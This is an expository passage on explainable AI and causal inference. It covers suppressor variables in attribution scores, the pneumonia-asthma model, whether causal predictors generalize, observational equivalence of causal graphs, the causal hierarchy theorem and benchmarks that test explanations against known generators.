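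An attribute like x₂, which improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another attribute, is called a *suppressor variable*. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker for it whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses the disease more accurately than one that uses the marker alone. A clinician who sees that sex affects the model's diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, or even that sex helps to cause it.

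The weight arises because x₁ is a collider, a common effect of y and d. Among people with the same value of x₁, those with a high d must have a low y. x₂ therefore carries information about the outcome once x₁ is known.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyzed common explanation methods on a noisier version of this problem. Only the first of the two attributes differed between the two classes being predicted, and correlated noise affected both attributes. They derived a formula for each method's score instead of running it on samples, so the results do not depend on a badly trained model or a small dataset. Integrated Gradients and both the interventional and observational forms of SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would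 reverse a decision, always changed the suppressor as well as the informative attribute. Keeping only the highest-scoring attributes would not reliably exclude the suppressor, because in some versions of the problem its weight was more than twice that of the informative attribute.

In the two-line example, both interventional and observational Shapley values give x₂ a nonzero score, even though it is independent of the outcome. Suppose y and d both average zero, and a person has y = 1 and d = 3, so that x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The model predicts 1. Interventional Shapley values divide this into +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. If y and d are normally distributed with equal variance, observational Shapley values are +1.5 and −0.5. Knowing x₂ alone leaves the average prediction at 0, but learning it after x₁ lowers the average from 2 to 1. The observational score for x₂ is the average of these two changes,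 0 and −1.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to attributes associated with the outcome. The paper argues that without it, people cannot safely use the scores to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world.

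The scores still describe the model correctly, since changing the number entered for x₂ changes the prediction. But if a person's real baseline d rises, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the prediction stays the same, so it is ambiguous to say that the model "uses" x₂. Haufe and colleagues apply this to a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be relying on a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another attribute. The weight alone doesn't show which, and the difference would matter greatly to a regulator.

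Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. They use the correlations in the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each attribute by its covariance with the model's output (how strongly the two vary together). In the two-line example the output is y, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ scores zero. But scores that meet this minimum requirement still don't identify causes, and Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary but not sufficient. For the best predictor in the tobacco example, Pattern gives cough the highest score and stained fingers the same score as smoking.

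It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues state that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they give hypothetical examples and do not count how often suppressors occur. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, and their formulas cover only a linear problem with two attributes. Still, a single counterexample is enough to show that a non-zero score does not by itself establish that an attribute is associated with the outcome.

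### What the pneumonia study did and did not establish

In the tobacco example, the equations show why the predictor gives weight to a symptom. With real records, someone has to find the reason, and the pneumonia study shows how difficult that can be even when everyone agrees that a pattern is misleading.

The asthma pattern is well supported, since several kinds of model found it, but the explanation for it has less support. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that intensive care saved the asthmatic patients, but they report no test of this. The attributes they list come from the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. None records treatment, so nobody could use them to compare asthmatics who went to intensive care with those who did not. The paper also gives no death rate to support its statement that asthmatics would have faced a much higher risk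 outside hospital. Both statements are medically plausible, but the second is hard to test ethically because a test would mean withholding care from people whom doctors consider to be in danger.

Another explanation, given in Caruana's slides, is that asthmatics seek care sooner. If this explained most of the pattern, many of these patients would have been less ill when doctors first saw them, and sending some of them home might have been less dangerous than the intensive-care explanation implies. The published analysis does not separate the two explanations.

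Caruana and colleagues are more cautious about chronic lung disease and chest pain, and would edit the model only if further investigation confirmed that medical care explained those patterns too. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana adds that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed them at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about those conditions.

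Another pattern in the same model came from doctors' behaviour. Blood urea nitrogen is a laboratory measurement that can indicate problems such as kidney damage or heart failure. Most patients had a recorded value of 0, meaning that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal. The model lowered the predicted risk for these patients, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for people who looked healthy. If so, a missing test helps predict risk because it reflects a doctor's lack of concern, and ordering fewer tests would not save lives.

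If the intensive-care explanation is right, asthma, unlike the missing test, actually lowered the risk of death in those hospitals, by prompting treatment. The model may therefore have relied on a cause and still have been dangerous to use for admissions, because an admissions policy would change that treatment.

### Whether causes predict better elsewhere

Even someone who only wants predictions might do better to use causes if the predictions have to work in a new place. Doctors in another hospital may treat asthma differently, and people in another town may take more cough medicine. A model that relies on symptoms or treatment habits could then fail, while the causes might still produce the outcome in the same way.

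The tobacco example can test this argument. The table compares the predictor that uses only lung damage, M, with the best predictor from the original population, (M + S)/2. Neither is refitted after the change.

| Population | Error variance of M | Error variance of (M + S)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disease produces half as much cough | 1 | 0.94 |
| Cough is unrelated to disease | 1 | 1.75 |
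| Lung damage does half as much harm | 1.5 | 0.63 |

The predictor based on the cause is equally accurate in the first three populations because the equation for disease stays the same. But the predictor that includes cough is more accurate until the link between disease and cough has lost slightly more than half its strength. In the last population, the equation for disease changes, and the predictor that includes cough is much more accurate because cough still depends on how much disease there is.

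Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, explain that a predictor using all the direct causes of an outcome has the smallest possible worst-case error when the other variables can change by any amount, provided the process that produces the outcome stays the same. They tested whether this advantage appears in real data, using 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset included different domains, such as groups of people, so they could train a model on some and test it on others.

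Nobody knows the true causes in these datasets, so Nastl and Hardt classified attributes using published research and, for some tasks, advice from a medical practitioner. They called an attribute *causal* only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected it. A wider set of *arguably causal* attributes also included those that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it, and those whose effect on the outcome was plausible but uncertain. They called an attribute *anti-causal* if the outcome almost certainly affected it and the reverse was hard to argue.

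One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with domains defined by race. The causal set contained four of the 25 attributes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change how people live. High blood pressure, heart disease and current health insurance were among the anti-causal attributes, since diabetes raises the risk of both conditions and its costs encourage people to get insurance.

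The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with every attribute were the most accurate in both the original and new domains, within the margins of error. Models with the arguably causal attributes likewise did at least as well as those with the smaller causal set. In seven tasks, models with only the causal attributes did little more than predict the most common answer. Models with every attribute also usually lost no more accuracy in a new domain than models with fewer. The causal set was clearly better on that measure in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where its accuracy was stable because the models gave the most common answer.

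Five tasks had anti-causal attributes. Used alone, these attributes predicted no better than a constant answer in the original domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Adding them to the causal attributes still improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks. Similarly, in the second row of the tobacco table, cough has become less reliable as a symptom but still helps prediction.

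The causal sets were often very small (five of 7,491 attributes in two hospital tasks), so part of the comparison is between few attributes and many. The study therefore shows what a modeller would lose by keeping only the most certain causes, not that a cause is a worse predictor than a non-cause. Some attributes are also likely to be mislabelled, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. To check whether a single mistake could explain the result, they removed attributes from the causal set and added others to the arguably causal set, one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of attributes per task. The only notable exceptions came from a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so these exceptions don't support causal selection.

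The first version of the paper had a more definite title, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. Its finding concerns these datasets, and Nastl and Hardt say it does not contradict the theory, whose assumptions they consider unlikely to hold in these datasets. They point out that causal relationships vary from place to place. For instance, smaller classes may improve teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. They also say that other research suggests causal methods could help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital. That task involves a large and specific change in treatment, unlike most of the differences between groups in their datasets.

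*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. It used Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each attribute's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. Many of the largest changes involved attributes that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the task of predicting income. For many of the other attributes, the relationship hardly changed, so including them gave the model information that remained reliable in the new domain.

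Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables were influencing both the attributes and the outcome, and either would break the theory's assumptions. A changed relationship could also mean that a real cause has a different effect in the new domain, as lung damage does in the last row of the tobacco table. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their causal attributes were approximations and might be confounded, so the two papers differ mainly in how they describe the evidence. Nastl and Hardt say that choosing causal attributes did not help in these datasets, while Machlanski and colleagues say that the datasets did not meet the conditions under which it should help.

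The reply also includes a simulation in which causal selection works. The outcome depends on one causal attribute, several attributes that Machlanski and colleagues call non-causal, and noise. The model with every attribute predicts better when all the relationships stay the same, but the model with only the causal attribute predicts better when the relationship between the non-causal attributes and the outcome reverses in the test data. However, the equation that generates the outcome includes the "non-causal" attributes on its right-hand side. If the equation is read as a structural causal model, these attributes are causes whose effects change sign. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of leaving out attributes with unstable relationships to the outcome, whether or not they are causes.

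## Why data alone do not settle what causes what

Nastl and Hardt had to label causes using knowledge from outside their datasets, because a table of observations usually fits several causal structures equally well, however many rows it has. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A model fitted to observations learns at most their joint distribution.
2. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.
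3. Some of those structures disagree about what an intervention would do.

If all three are true, neither more data nor a better fit can decide between such structures.

Suppose two worlds differ in what causes what but produce the same joint distribution. Any sample is then equally probable in both. Fitting a model, testing it on new cases and computing its attributions use only samples, so their results are also equally probable in both worlds, whether the model is a linear regression or a large neural network. A larger sample does not help distinguish the worlds, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution they share. If the effect of some variable is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, any estimate of that effect must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

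This limit applies to data from observation alone. Experiments, records from varied environments and text can provide further information. A language model can repeat that smoking damages the lungs if its training text includes that fact, but other people made the discovery. In a 2026 preprint, Roy and Parbhoo make the stronger claim that three standard ways of training or prompting language models produce predictors that cannot distinguish between causal graphs whose observational data are merely similar. If the distributions are identical, no method can distinguish the graphs from observational data alone, so that case needs no special theorem about language models.

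### Five structures with the same distribution

The tobacco example proves the second and third premises. Assume that its noise terms are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the normal distribution. Without their arrowheads, the links between the variables form a line:

F — X — M — Y — S

The true system starts from smoking (X). But the probability of any pair of values can be factored in either direction:

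P(X) · P(M given X) = P(M) · P(X given M)

The left side describes smoking causing lung damage, and the right side describes the reverse. In the original equations, M = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The reversed equation is X = M/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2. The new noise term, X − M/2, is uncorrelated with M. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, it is also independent of M, as a structural causal model with no hidden common causes requires.

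Reversing this link makes lung damage the root, the variable that all the arrows lead away from. Reversing the next link as well makes disease the root, and reversing the one after that makes cough the root. If we instead reverse only the link between smoking and stained fingers in the true system, the root is stained fingers. For each case, the table gives the equations, with the variance of each noise term in brackets, and the effect of each attribute on disease.

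| Root | Equations | F | X | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | F = noise (2); X = F/2 + noise (1/2); M = X + noise (1); Y = M + noise (1); S = Y + noise (1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | X = noise (1); F = X + noise (1); M = X + noise (1); Y = M + noise (1); S = Y + noise (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | M = noise (2); X = M/2 + noise (1/2); F = X + noise (1); Y = M + noise (1); S = Y + noise (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
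| Y | Y = noise (3); M = 2Y/3 + noise (2/3); X = M/2 + noise (1/2); F = X + noise (1); S = Y + noise (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | S = noise (4); Y = 3S/4 + noise (3/4); M = 2Y/3 + noise (2/3); X = M/2 + noise (1/2); F = X + noise (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The variances of F, X, M, Y and S are 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in every row, and the covariances are also the same. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the five systems are observationally equivalent. The best predictor of disease is still (M + S)/2 in all of them. Neither of its weights, 0.5 for lung damage and 0.5 for cough, matches the true effect in any row.

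Most readers will rightly reject the last row because they know from medicine, not from the data, that coughs don't cause lung disease. If the columns were labeled only with letters, an analyst with unlimited records would have no grounds for preferring one row to another.

Weighting the candidates by their probability doesn't remove the problem. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, analyse a method that learns from simulated causal systems and then estimates effects from a table of observations. If several structures fit the observations equally well, its ideal estimate converges, under certain regularity conditions, to an average of their effects, weighted by the probabilities the method gave those structures before it saw the table. If the method initially gave the five systems above equal probabilities, its estimates would settle at 0.4 for smoking and 0.6 for lung damage,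 neither of which is the true effect in any of the five.

### Markov equivalence

Observations can still rule out many structures. Two causal graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same conditional independences. Graphs without loops or hidden common causes are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked.

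The line from F to S has four links, each of which can point either way, so there are 16 ways to draw the arrows. Only the five in the table have no collider, and the data exclude the other 11. For example, if the arrows ran X → M ← Y, smoking and disease would be independent, but their covariance is 1.

A collider can also settle the direction of links that would otherwise remain open. Suppose dust at work accounts for part of the noise in lung damage, and someone starts to measure it. Dust and smoking are independent, but they become related among people with the same lung damage. Of the possible directions for the two links, only smoking → lung damage ← dust produces that pattern. The link between lung damage and disease must then point towards disease, since otherwise disease would be independent of smoking. Similarly, the link between disease and cough must point towards cough.

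Measuring this extra variable would settle the effects of smoking, lung damage and cough. It would still be unclear whether smoking causes stained fingers or the reverse, so the effect of stained fingers could be either 0 or 0.5. Flaxman and colleagues note more generally that the effects can be identified without identifying the whole graph, because different graphs may agree on the effects.

When the data are consistent with several causal graphs, an analysis may have to report several answers. *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data* (2026) does this for causal Shapley values, which account for causal relations among the attributes. Its method learns a set of Markov equivalent graphs from the data and computes a list of explanations for each prediction.

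This reasoning also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel. A further system with the tobacco distribution shows why the assumption is necessary:

- Y = X + noise (variance 2)
- M = X/2 + Y/2 + noise (variance 1/2)
- X, F and S keep their original equations.

Here smoking causes disease directly, and both cause lung damage. Smoking still has an effect of 1 on disease, but lung damage has none. Holding lung damage fixed creates a negative association between its two causes, and with these coefficients it exactly cancels smoking's positive effect on disease. The data therefore show the same conditional independence as before. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe assumptions of this kind as "arguably mild". An exact cancellation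 would be a remarkable coincidence, but a near-cancellation is less remarkable and can look the same in a finite sample.

### Inferring direction from the noise

The reversals in the five-row table depended on Gaussian noise, which made the new noise term independent of the new cause. With other distributions, the two are usually dependent, and an analyst can use that dependence to infer the causal direction.

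This is easy to check with two fair coin flips, one setting smoking to 1 or −1 and the other setting the noise in lung damage to 1 or −1. The variances and covariance are the same as before, so the reversed equation is again X = M/2 + noise. The table gives the four equally likely cases.

| X | Noise in M | M = X + noise | Noise in the reversed equation, X − M/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
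| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

In the true direction, the noise in M is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever X is. In the reversed direction, the noise is always 0 when M is 2 or −2, and never 0 when M is 0. This noise is uncorrelated with M but depends on it, so a linear model with independent noise fits only in the true direction.

This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. If all the equations are linear, there are no causal loops, and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine the whole graph and every effect. If all five noise terms in the tobacco example were coin flips, LiNGAM could recover every arrow. The best linear predictor would still be (M + S)/2, with the same misleading weights, because those depend only on the variances and covariances, so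 finding the direction of the arrows from the data takes a separate analysis.

That analysis can also be wrong. Lung damage could instead come first, with values of −2, 0 or 2 and probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. People with a value of 2 would then smoke more than average (X = 1), people with −2 would smoke less (X = −1), and a coin flip would decide for those with 0. The joint distribution of smoking and lung damage would be exactly the one in the table above, but smoking would have no effect on lung damage. LiNGAM would still return an arrow from smoking to lung damage, because its assumption of linear equations, not the data, excludes this case. One may find that assumption more natural than noise that matters only at 0.

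An analyst can check whether the noise looks Gaussian, and can reject LiNGAM if the estimated noise depends on the supposed cause in both directions. But passing these checks does not prove that the true equations are linear or that there is no hidden cause. Noise that is the sum of many small independent influences also tends to be nearly Gaussian, and the closer it is to Gaussian, the more data it takes to tell the two directions apart.

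In additive-noise models, the outcome is some function of the cause, usually a curved rather than a linear one, plus noise that still does not depend on the cause. These models can reveal the causal direction even when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose B = A³ + noise, with noise between −1 and 1. When B is 0, A can be anywhere from −1 to 1. When B is 27, A must be between about 2.96 and 3.04. An equation with B as the cause would therefore need noise that shrinks as B grows, which violates the assumption that the noise does not depend on the cause.

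The conclusion then depends on whether the noise adds to the outcome in this way. If the noise multiplies the outcome instead, the assumption fails for the raw measurements but may hold for their logarithms, so the choice of scale can affect the answer. Flaxman and colleagues note that additive-noise models identify the causal direction only under further asymmetry conditions. The straight line with Gaussian noise, for example, is symmetrical enough to fit in both directions.

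*Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes the general strategy as restricting the possible causal models through assumptions about their structure or the form of their equations. Both methods are therefore consistent with the underdetermination argument. They use assumptions to rule out all but one of the structures that fit the data, so the result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

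### Hidden common causes

So far, each noise term has affected only one measured variable. In practice, researchers rarely measure every possible common cause of two variables. Suppose an analyst has records of stained fingers and disease but not of smoking. In each system below, smoking has variance 1, and the stained-fingers variable equals smoking plus noise of variance 1. The systems differ only in how disease arises.

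| Equation for disease (variance of the noise) | Effect of stained fingers on disease |
|---|---|
| Y = X + noise (2) | 0 |
| Y = F/2 + noise (5/2) | 0.5 |
| Y = F − X + noise (2) | 1 |
| Y = 2X − F/2 + noise (1/2) | −0.5 |

All four systems give stained fingers a variance of 2, disease a variance of 3, and the two a covariance of 1. If the noise is Gaussian, the analyst sees the same distribution in each case and fits the same predictor, F/2. Yet stained fingers are irrelevant in the first system, harmful in the next two and protective in the last. A hidden cause that accounted for more of the variation in stained fingers would allow more extreme effects in both directions. The size of the effect has no limit unless the analyst assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden cause.

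Hidden causes can also conceal an effect completely. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case that amounts to four equally common types of patient. Two types take a treatment and two don't, and in each pair one type recovers and the other doesn't. Half of each group recovers, so treatment and recovery are independent. But the untreated patients who don't recover are the one type the treatment would have cured, so treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

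Colliders provide less information when hidden causes are possible. The pattern among smoking, dust and lung damage would still show that lung damage causes neither smoking nor dust, but not that smoking causes lung damage, because a hidden variable that influenced both could produce the same pattern.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues generalise the argument by sorting statements about a system into three layers. Layer 1, "seeing", contains every statement about the joint distribution of the observed variables. Layer 2, "doing", adds statements about what would happen after an intervention. Layer 3, "imagining", adds statements about what would have happened to the same individuals in different circumstances.

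They illustrate the layers with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension, and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

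In the observed data, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, so the drug appears to raise survival by 42 percentage points. But if everyone took it, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody did, so its average effect is −15 points. At layer 3, which concerns counterfactuals, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. The doctors were giving most of their patients the right treatment, even though giving everyone the drug would be disastrous.

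Records of treatment and survival put some limits on the drug's effect. Giving everyone the drug would change nothing for the 29% who already took it. The survivors among them make up 21.5% of all patients. The records don't show how the other 71% would have responded to the drug, so survival with universal treatment could be anywhere from 21.5% to 92.5%. The same reasoning puts survival without the drug between 22.7% and 51.7%. The effect must therefore lie between −30 and +70 percentage points. This range includes the true value but doesn't show whether the drug helps or harms. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, a range obtained this way always includes zero.

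A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one when the facts at the lower layer determine those at the higher layer. For example, layer 2 collapses to layer 1 for a particular system if every structural causal model with the same observed variables and the same layer-1 facts also has the same layer-2 facts. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the set of structural causal models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure is the standard mathematical notion of volume, applied here to a space in which each point stands for all the models that agree on all three layers. The proof assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops, but it allows hidden common causes.

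Bareinboim and colleagues say informally that the layers "almost never" collapse, meaning that if someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth probability distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. A collapse is still possible. In one of their examples, a fair coin sets X, Y copies X, and the layer-2 facts determine everything at layer 3. Nobody knows whether real systems arise like random draws from a smooth distribution, so we can't use this result to estimate how often their layers collapse.

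Bareinboim and colleagues show that layer 2 (intervention) never collapses to layer 1 (observation), which is a stronger result than "almost never". If any of the observed variables are related, we can construct a second model in which one hidden variable sets all of them directly. This model has the same joint distribution as the first, but no observed variable affects any other. If the variables are unrelated, we can add a dependence that does not appear in the observations, as with the four types of patient.

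The step from layer 2 to layer 3 matters for explaining single cases. Suppose that in a perfect randomised trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A doctor can't tell from the trial alone whether the drug is why a particular patient failed to recover.

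The theorem establishes that when the only information comes from the lower layer, some causal question remains open, but not that every one does. Bareinboim and colleagues deny that it is a general impossibility result for causal inference. In the drug example, suppose someone knows that doctors' decisions depend on hypertension and on nothing else related to survival. Taking the drug is associated with a survival rate 30 points higher among patients with hypertension and 29 points lower among those without it. Weighting these differences by group size gives the correct effect of −15 points.

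Knowledge of how doctors decide had to come from outside the records. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise state in *Causal Inference* that studying the consequences of interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) adds that the observed data cannot directly test such assumptions.

### Explanations that take a causal model as an input

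Karimi (2026) applies this reasoning to explainable AI. In a position paper, he argues that the field's disagreements persist because researchers neglect the causal model that governs the system being explained, which he regards as the standard for a correct explanation. He also claims to prove that causal models are both necessary and sufficient for explanation. That requirement is easy to meet for questions about a predictive model, because the program itself is the causal system, but for questions about a disease, someone has to supply the causal model.

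Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) cite the causal hierarchy theorem for the claim that data almost never identify a full structural causal model. Their paper, *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (technical report R-135, Causal Artificial Intelligence Lab, Columbia University), then assumes that a causal model exists and defines an explanation for a single event on that basis.

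For each set of attributes, the method compares the actual outcome with the outcome the same person would have had if those attributes had taken a randomly chosen person's values and everything they affect had changed accordingly. It then averages each attribute's contribution over all the orders in which attributes can be added to the set, as in Shapley's formula. Lee and colleagues call the results *counterfactual Shapley values*. One of their requirements, "causal admissibility", is that an attribute must score zero if it could not have affected the outcome.

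Two rows of the five-row table show how much scores under the definition depend on the causal model. For a person whose five variables all equal 2, smoking and lung damage each score 1 if smoking is the root, while stained fingers and cough score 0. If cough is the root, cough scores 1.5 and everything else scores 0. The person, the records and the best predictor are the same in both cases, so no method that used only the records and the predictor could give the right scores in both. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' definition of an attribution as a function whose inputs include the structural causal model.

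Their experiments test the definition on image classifiers. One experiment uses coloured handwritten digits. Hue is correlated with the digit, except that zeros are white and have no visible hue. One classifier uses the colours, and another first converts the images to greyscale. Observational Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Interventional values for hue were 0 in the greyscale classifier, but in the colour classifier they were nonzero even for white zeros. Lee and colleagues could compute only upper and lower bounds for the counterfactual values, because even interventional data do not determine layer-3 quantities. For white zeros, the bounds always included a value of 0, as they should.

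In another experiment, they used photographs of faces and two classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. They assumed that smiling can cause an open mouth but never close one, and judged the scores by whether they matched what this implies. The counterfactual values matched better than the others. This supports the definition if the assumed causal relations are right, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could learn those relations from the photographs.

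## Testing explanations where the true generator is known

In their experiment with photographs of faces, Lee and colleagues had to assume how smiling affects whether the mouth is open. An experimenter who writes the program that produces the data doesn't need such an assumption.

Even when the generator is known, there is often more than one correct answer to compare an explanation with, and the experimenter has to choose. In the tobacco example, at least three sets of numbers could serve as the truth about disease.

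| Attribute | Effect of changing it | Effect of changing it with the other attributes held fixed | Correlation with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (X) | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Lung damage (M) | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Stained fingers (F) | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Cough (S) | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

An experimenter who uses the last column will count a high score for cough as a success. One who uses the middle column will count any importance assigned to smoking as a mistake, even though smoking starts the process. Published tests use different kinds of truth, so a method that does well by one standard may do badly by another.

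### The 2008 experiment

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko created five artificial classification problems and specified the true explanation for each, which was the scores its attributes should receive. They trained five learning algorithms, including naive Bayes and a neural network, on 1,000 cases of each problem and tested them on another 1,000. They then measured the distance between the scores EXPLAIN produced and the true scores, with 0 meaning an exact match.

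On every problem, the algorithm best suited to it came closest to the stipulated explanation. This fits the expectation that better models allow better explanations at the domain level. But the better-suited algorithm is not always noticeably more accurate. On a problem named condInd, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 0.90 and the neural network 0.89, yet the network's explanations were more than four times as far from the stipulated explanation (0.27 against 0.06).

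This gap can arise because accuracy depends only on whether the predicted class is right, while EXPLAIN's scores depend on the predicted probabilities. Suppose two models each use two yes-or-no attributes, and the four combinations of values are equally common. The table gives the probability of class 1.

| Attributes (A1, A2) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
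| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Both models always predict class 1, so they have the same accuracy on any data. For the case (1, 1), EXPLAIN gives A1 a score of 0.15 and A2 a score of 0.05 in the first model, and the reverse in the second. At most one of these explanations can match the generator, and accuracy can't show which, if either, does.

Naive Bayes had an advantage on condInd because it treats each attribute as separate evidence about the class, which matches the problem's structure. The generator picks the class and then produces the attributes from it. On a causal reading, the class causes the attributes, as disease causes cough in the tobacco example, so changing an attribute would not change the class and every intervention effect would be 0. The stipulated "true explanation" is therefore a weight of relevance, which measures how strongly an attribute indicates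 the class. This interpretation is based on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's description of the problem, but they do not draw this conclusion themselves.

On that reading, the distance of 0.06 means that the method measures association well. A method that did equally well on the tobacco data would give cough a high score. The result would be stronger evidence about causes if the class were computed from the attributes, as in the four-attribute rule Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko use to illustrate EXPLAIN, because changing an attribute there can change the class.

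### Whether attributions recover the equation for the outcome

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of this kind (since revised) on two popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by running the model on slightly altered copies of the case, fitting a simple linear model to the results, and using its coefficients as scores.

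They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, with 10, 20 or 30 attributes. They varied the strength of a correlation between two attributes, the number of squared terms in the equation for the outcome, and the number of terms that multiplied two attributes together. For each dataset they trained several kinds of model, kept the best one and explained it. They then compared the explanations with the generator in two ways:

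- **Direction** is the share of tests in which the score for an attribute moved the same way as the true outcome when the attribute changed and the others stayed fixed.
- **Strength** is the rank correlation between the importance of the attributes according to the explanation and their importance when the same method explains the generator itself.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but the results varied widely between datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5, which Wang and colleagues regard as a severe error in the ranking. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing. A researcher with real data would not know whether their dataset was one of the bad cases.

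The generator made the task easier than it would be with most real data. It calculates the outcome from the attributes, so no attribute is a symptom of the outcome, and no hidden variable influences both. The high averages are therefore weak evidence about data that include a symptom, such as a cough. The failures are more informative because they occurred without these difficulties.

The test was harsh in one respect, because a third of the datasets use the highest correlation setting, which makes one attribute an exact copy of another. No model can learn from such data which of the two the outcome depends on. Wang and colleagues found that correlation between attributes was the main property of the data that made explanations worse, but the exact copies may account for part of that finding.

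To test whether accuracy helps, they also trained models in four accuracy bands between 0.70 and 0.90. SHAP's direction score rose by about 0.10 on average for each 0.05 increase in accuracy. This is direct evidence that, when all the attributes are causes, a more accurate model tends to reflect the generator more faithfully.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". Their evidence supports "insufficient" well. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked each model's attributes by SHAP score. In one dataset with 20 attributes, the same attribute ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect.

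Calling high accuracy "necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because accuracy also depends on how noisy the outcome is. A model can match the generator perfectly and still predict poorly. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of people downloading an app, the model was only about 72% accurate, which they attributed largely to the noise they had put into the outcome. In the tobacco example, adding cough to a model that uses only lung damage makes it more accurate but moves its weights further from the true effects.

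Accuracy can't identify the bad cases, but Wang and colleagues found that disagreement between good models is a warning sign. Across datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the strength score, but only 0.33 with the direction score. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless as a guide to strength, with a correlation of 0.09. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to distrust an explanation, but good models can also agree on a wrong one. With enough tobacco data, for example, every well-fitted linear model would converge on (M + S)/2 and give cough half the weight.

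Averaging the explanations of the ten models did not solve the problem either. It is unclear whether averaging helped SHAP at all, because the main text reports an improvement in direction while the appendix reports a significant decline.

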